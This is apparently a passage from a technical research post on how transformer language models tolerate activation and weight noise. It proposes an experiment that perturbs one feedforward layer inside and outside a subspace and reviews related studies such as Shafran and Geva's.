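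Yang and colleagues chose weight noise for their picture-naming study partly because it can be increased gradually, whereas setting activations to zero tends to cause sudden failure. They also point out that replacing one component's activation with another's tests whether that component is sufficient for a behaviour, rather than how much damage a layer can take. Results from these methods therefore can't simply be pooled as evidence for one explanation.

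Comparing models before and after training helps rule out explanations that depend only on the architecture. Janiak and colleagues found that stable regions emerge during training, and the narrowing of OLMo's Jacobians was also absent before training. These findings count against the sum over layers as a complete explanation, but are consistent with both the few-directions and noise-suppression explanations. Loss is a poor measure for this comparison because random changes to untrained weights hardly ever raise or lower it. KL divergence, measured relative to the size of the model's normal responses, is more informative.

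If a meaningful direction does more harm than a random one, the model may have a thresholded response, or it may just be more sensitive to some directions than others. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) took the average activation on texts that express a concept and subtracted the average on neutral texts. Small changes along the resulting directions had 90% more effect on the token scores than changes along random ones. The Jacobian alone accounts for this difference, without a threshold. Only a comparison of pure directions with mixtures, as in the L^p test, can separate the two explanations.

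Another way to separate the two views is to compare perturbations of real and synthetic activations. A fixed set of important directions would be equally important at both. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* built synthetic activations from autoencoder directions with realistic statistics, but they lacked the plateaus found around real activations. Either the synthetic activations were missing something the model relies on, or the sensitive directions depend on the activation. The second possibility is compatible with a version of the few-directions view.

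### A decisive experiment

An experiment that separates the explanations would perturb one feedforward layer, keep the noise inside or outside a proposed subspace, and change how the rest of the model responds. It could run as follows:

1. On one set of texts, find the k input directions that contribute most to the layer's output, counting both how strongly the layer stretches each direction and how much real activations vary along it. Choose k random directions as a control.
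2. On other texts, draw random noise at each token and split it into the parts inside and outside the subspace. Rescale both parts to the same length and add each, in a separate run, to the layer's input after normalisation.
3. Record the change Δ in the layer's output.
4. Run the rest of the model in three ways: with the later layers' outputs frozen at their clean values, with the later layers replaced by their linear approximation, and normally.
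5. Repeat at many noise lengths, on an untrained checkpoint, and with random weights in the perturbed layer.

The noise is added after normalisation because noise added before it would shrink the signal even if the layer were insensitive to the noise itself. Restricting the noise to a random k-dimensional subspace helps distinguish a threshold response from a quadratic one. If the model responds only above a threshold, noise of the same length does more harm when it is concentrated in a few directions. If the response is quadratic, noise in a random subspace does as much harm on average as isotropic noise, whatever k is.

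For the linear version, let J be the Jacobian from the layer's output to the token scores and p the vector of next-token probabilities. The predicted divergence is

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J Δ.

An experimenter needs only the product of the matrix J with Δ, which takes about as much computation as one additional run of the model.

Under the few-directions view of a single layer, noise outside the subspace should produce a small Δ regardless of how the rest of the model runs. If Δ is large but the output barely changes, later layers are providing the protection, and comparing the three runs shows what kind it is. For example, if some noise gives a KL divergence of 0.40 with the later layers frozen and 0.10 in both other runs, the later layers' ordinary linear response has reduced the divergence by three quarters, as when one layer opposes another. Doubling the noise raises the linear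 prediction to 0.40. If the normal run then gives 1.5, the noise has crossed a threshold.

If the model suppresses noise, the harm exceeds the linear prediction once the noise is large enough to push the model off the plateau. The Jacobian is computed at the clean activation, in the middle of the plateau, where the response is already flat, so the linear version stays nearly flat however large the noise becomes. At very large noise the real curve falls below the prediction again, because a model that has lost all useful information can't get much worse.

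The same experiment can test weight noise by applying the random matrix E only to the part of the input inside the subspace, or only to the part outside it. With P as the projection onto the subspace, the noise matrices are EP and E(I − P), rescaled to equal size. EP will cause much larger errors than E(I − P) if real inputs lie mostly inside a small subspace, and errors of about the same size if they are spread evenly. This test doesn't require running the later layers, and it directly checks the condition that must hold for the few-directions view to explain protection against weight noise.

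### Which parts researchers have done

Shafran and Geva have tested the linear version of the later layers, with noise in the residual stream instead of in a feedforward layer's input. They added noise in 64 random directions at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128 in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The observed KL divergence closely matched the quadratic prediction. They also computed the number of directions over which the sensitivity is spread, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the sensitivity matrix. Its median was between 23 and 47, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the stream's dimensions, and the sensitive subspace varied with the context.

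This favours plain geometry over thresholds for random noise, but the evidence is limited. The main comparison used activations 60% of the way through the models, where fewer layers remain to sharpen a plateau. The prediction also grows about 180,000-fold over that range of strengths, so a threshold that changed the result by a factor of two would be easy to overlook. In the GPT-2 small data from *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 raised the median KL divergence 5.5-fold, compared with fourfold for a quadratic response, which hints at a threshold effect of this kind.

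*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) compared noise inside and outside a subspace of the residual stream that the study had fitted to a task's concept. It used questions that a model had answered correctly from a few examples in the prompt. With noise about twice as long as the activation, accuracy fell to just over 20% when the noise lay inside the subspace, but stayed near two thirds when the noise lay outside it or was isotropic. Isotropic noise lies mostly outside a small subspace, so similar results for these last two conditions are expected. Small noise had little effect in any of the three conditions, which fits either a plateau or a score that changes only when the top answer does.

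*SubRot* (2026), a method for compressing models that process both images and text, made a similar comparison in each layer by adding noise of equal size to the directions that most affect the loss and to the rest. In nearly all layers, the ratio between the two resulting changes in loss was larger than the corresponding ratio for noise in text tokens and noise in image tokens. It also found directions along which a push of a fixed sign lowered the loss in every sample and layer. Random noise pushes both ways along these directions, so the first-order gains and losses cancel on average. The decisive experiment should therefore measure KL divergence as well as loss.

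*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) provides a definition of the subspace for the linear version. It separates directions that affect the output from those that leave the token scores unchanged to first order, up to a shift common to all tokens. Both kinds of direction depend on the layers after the perturbed one, so this definition differs from one based on the input directions of a single feedforward layer. Applying both definitions to the same model would show whether noise disappears inside the perturbed layer or only later.

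Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of later feedforward layers, but while moving between real activations rather than adding random noise. None of these experiments adds noise only to the input of one feedforward layer, or compares frozen, linear and normal later layers in the same runs. The control with random weights has been run only for subspace patching, where it changed the interpretation of the result.
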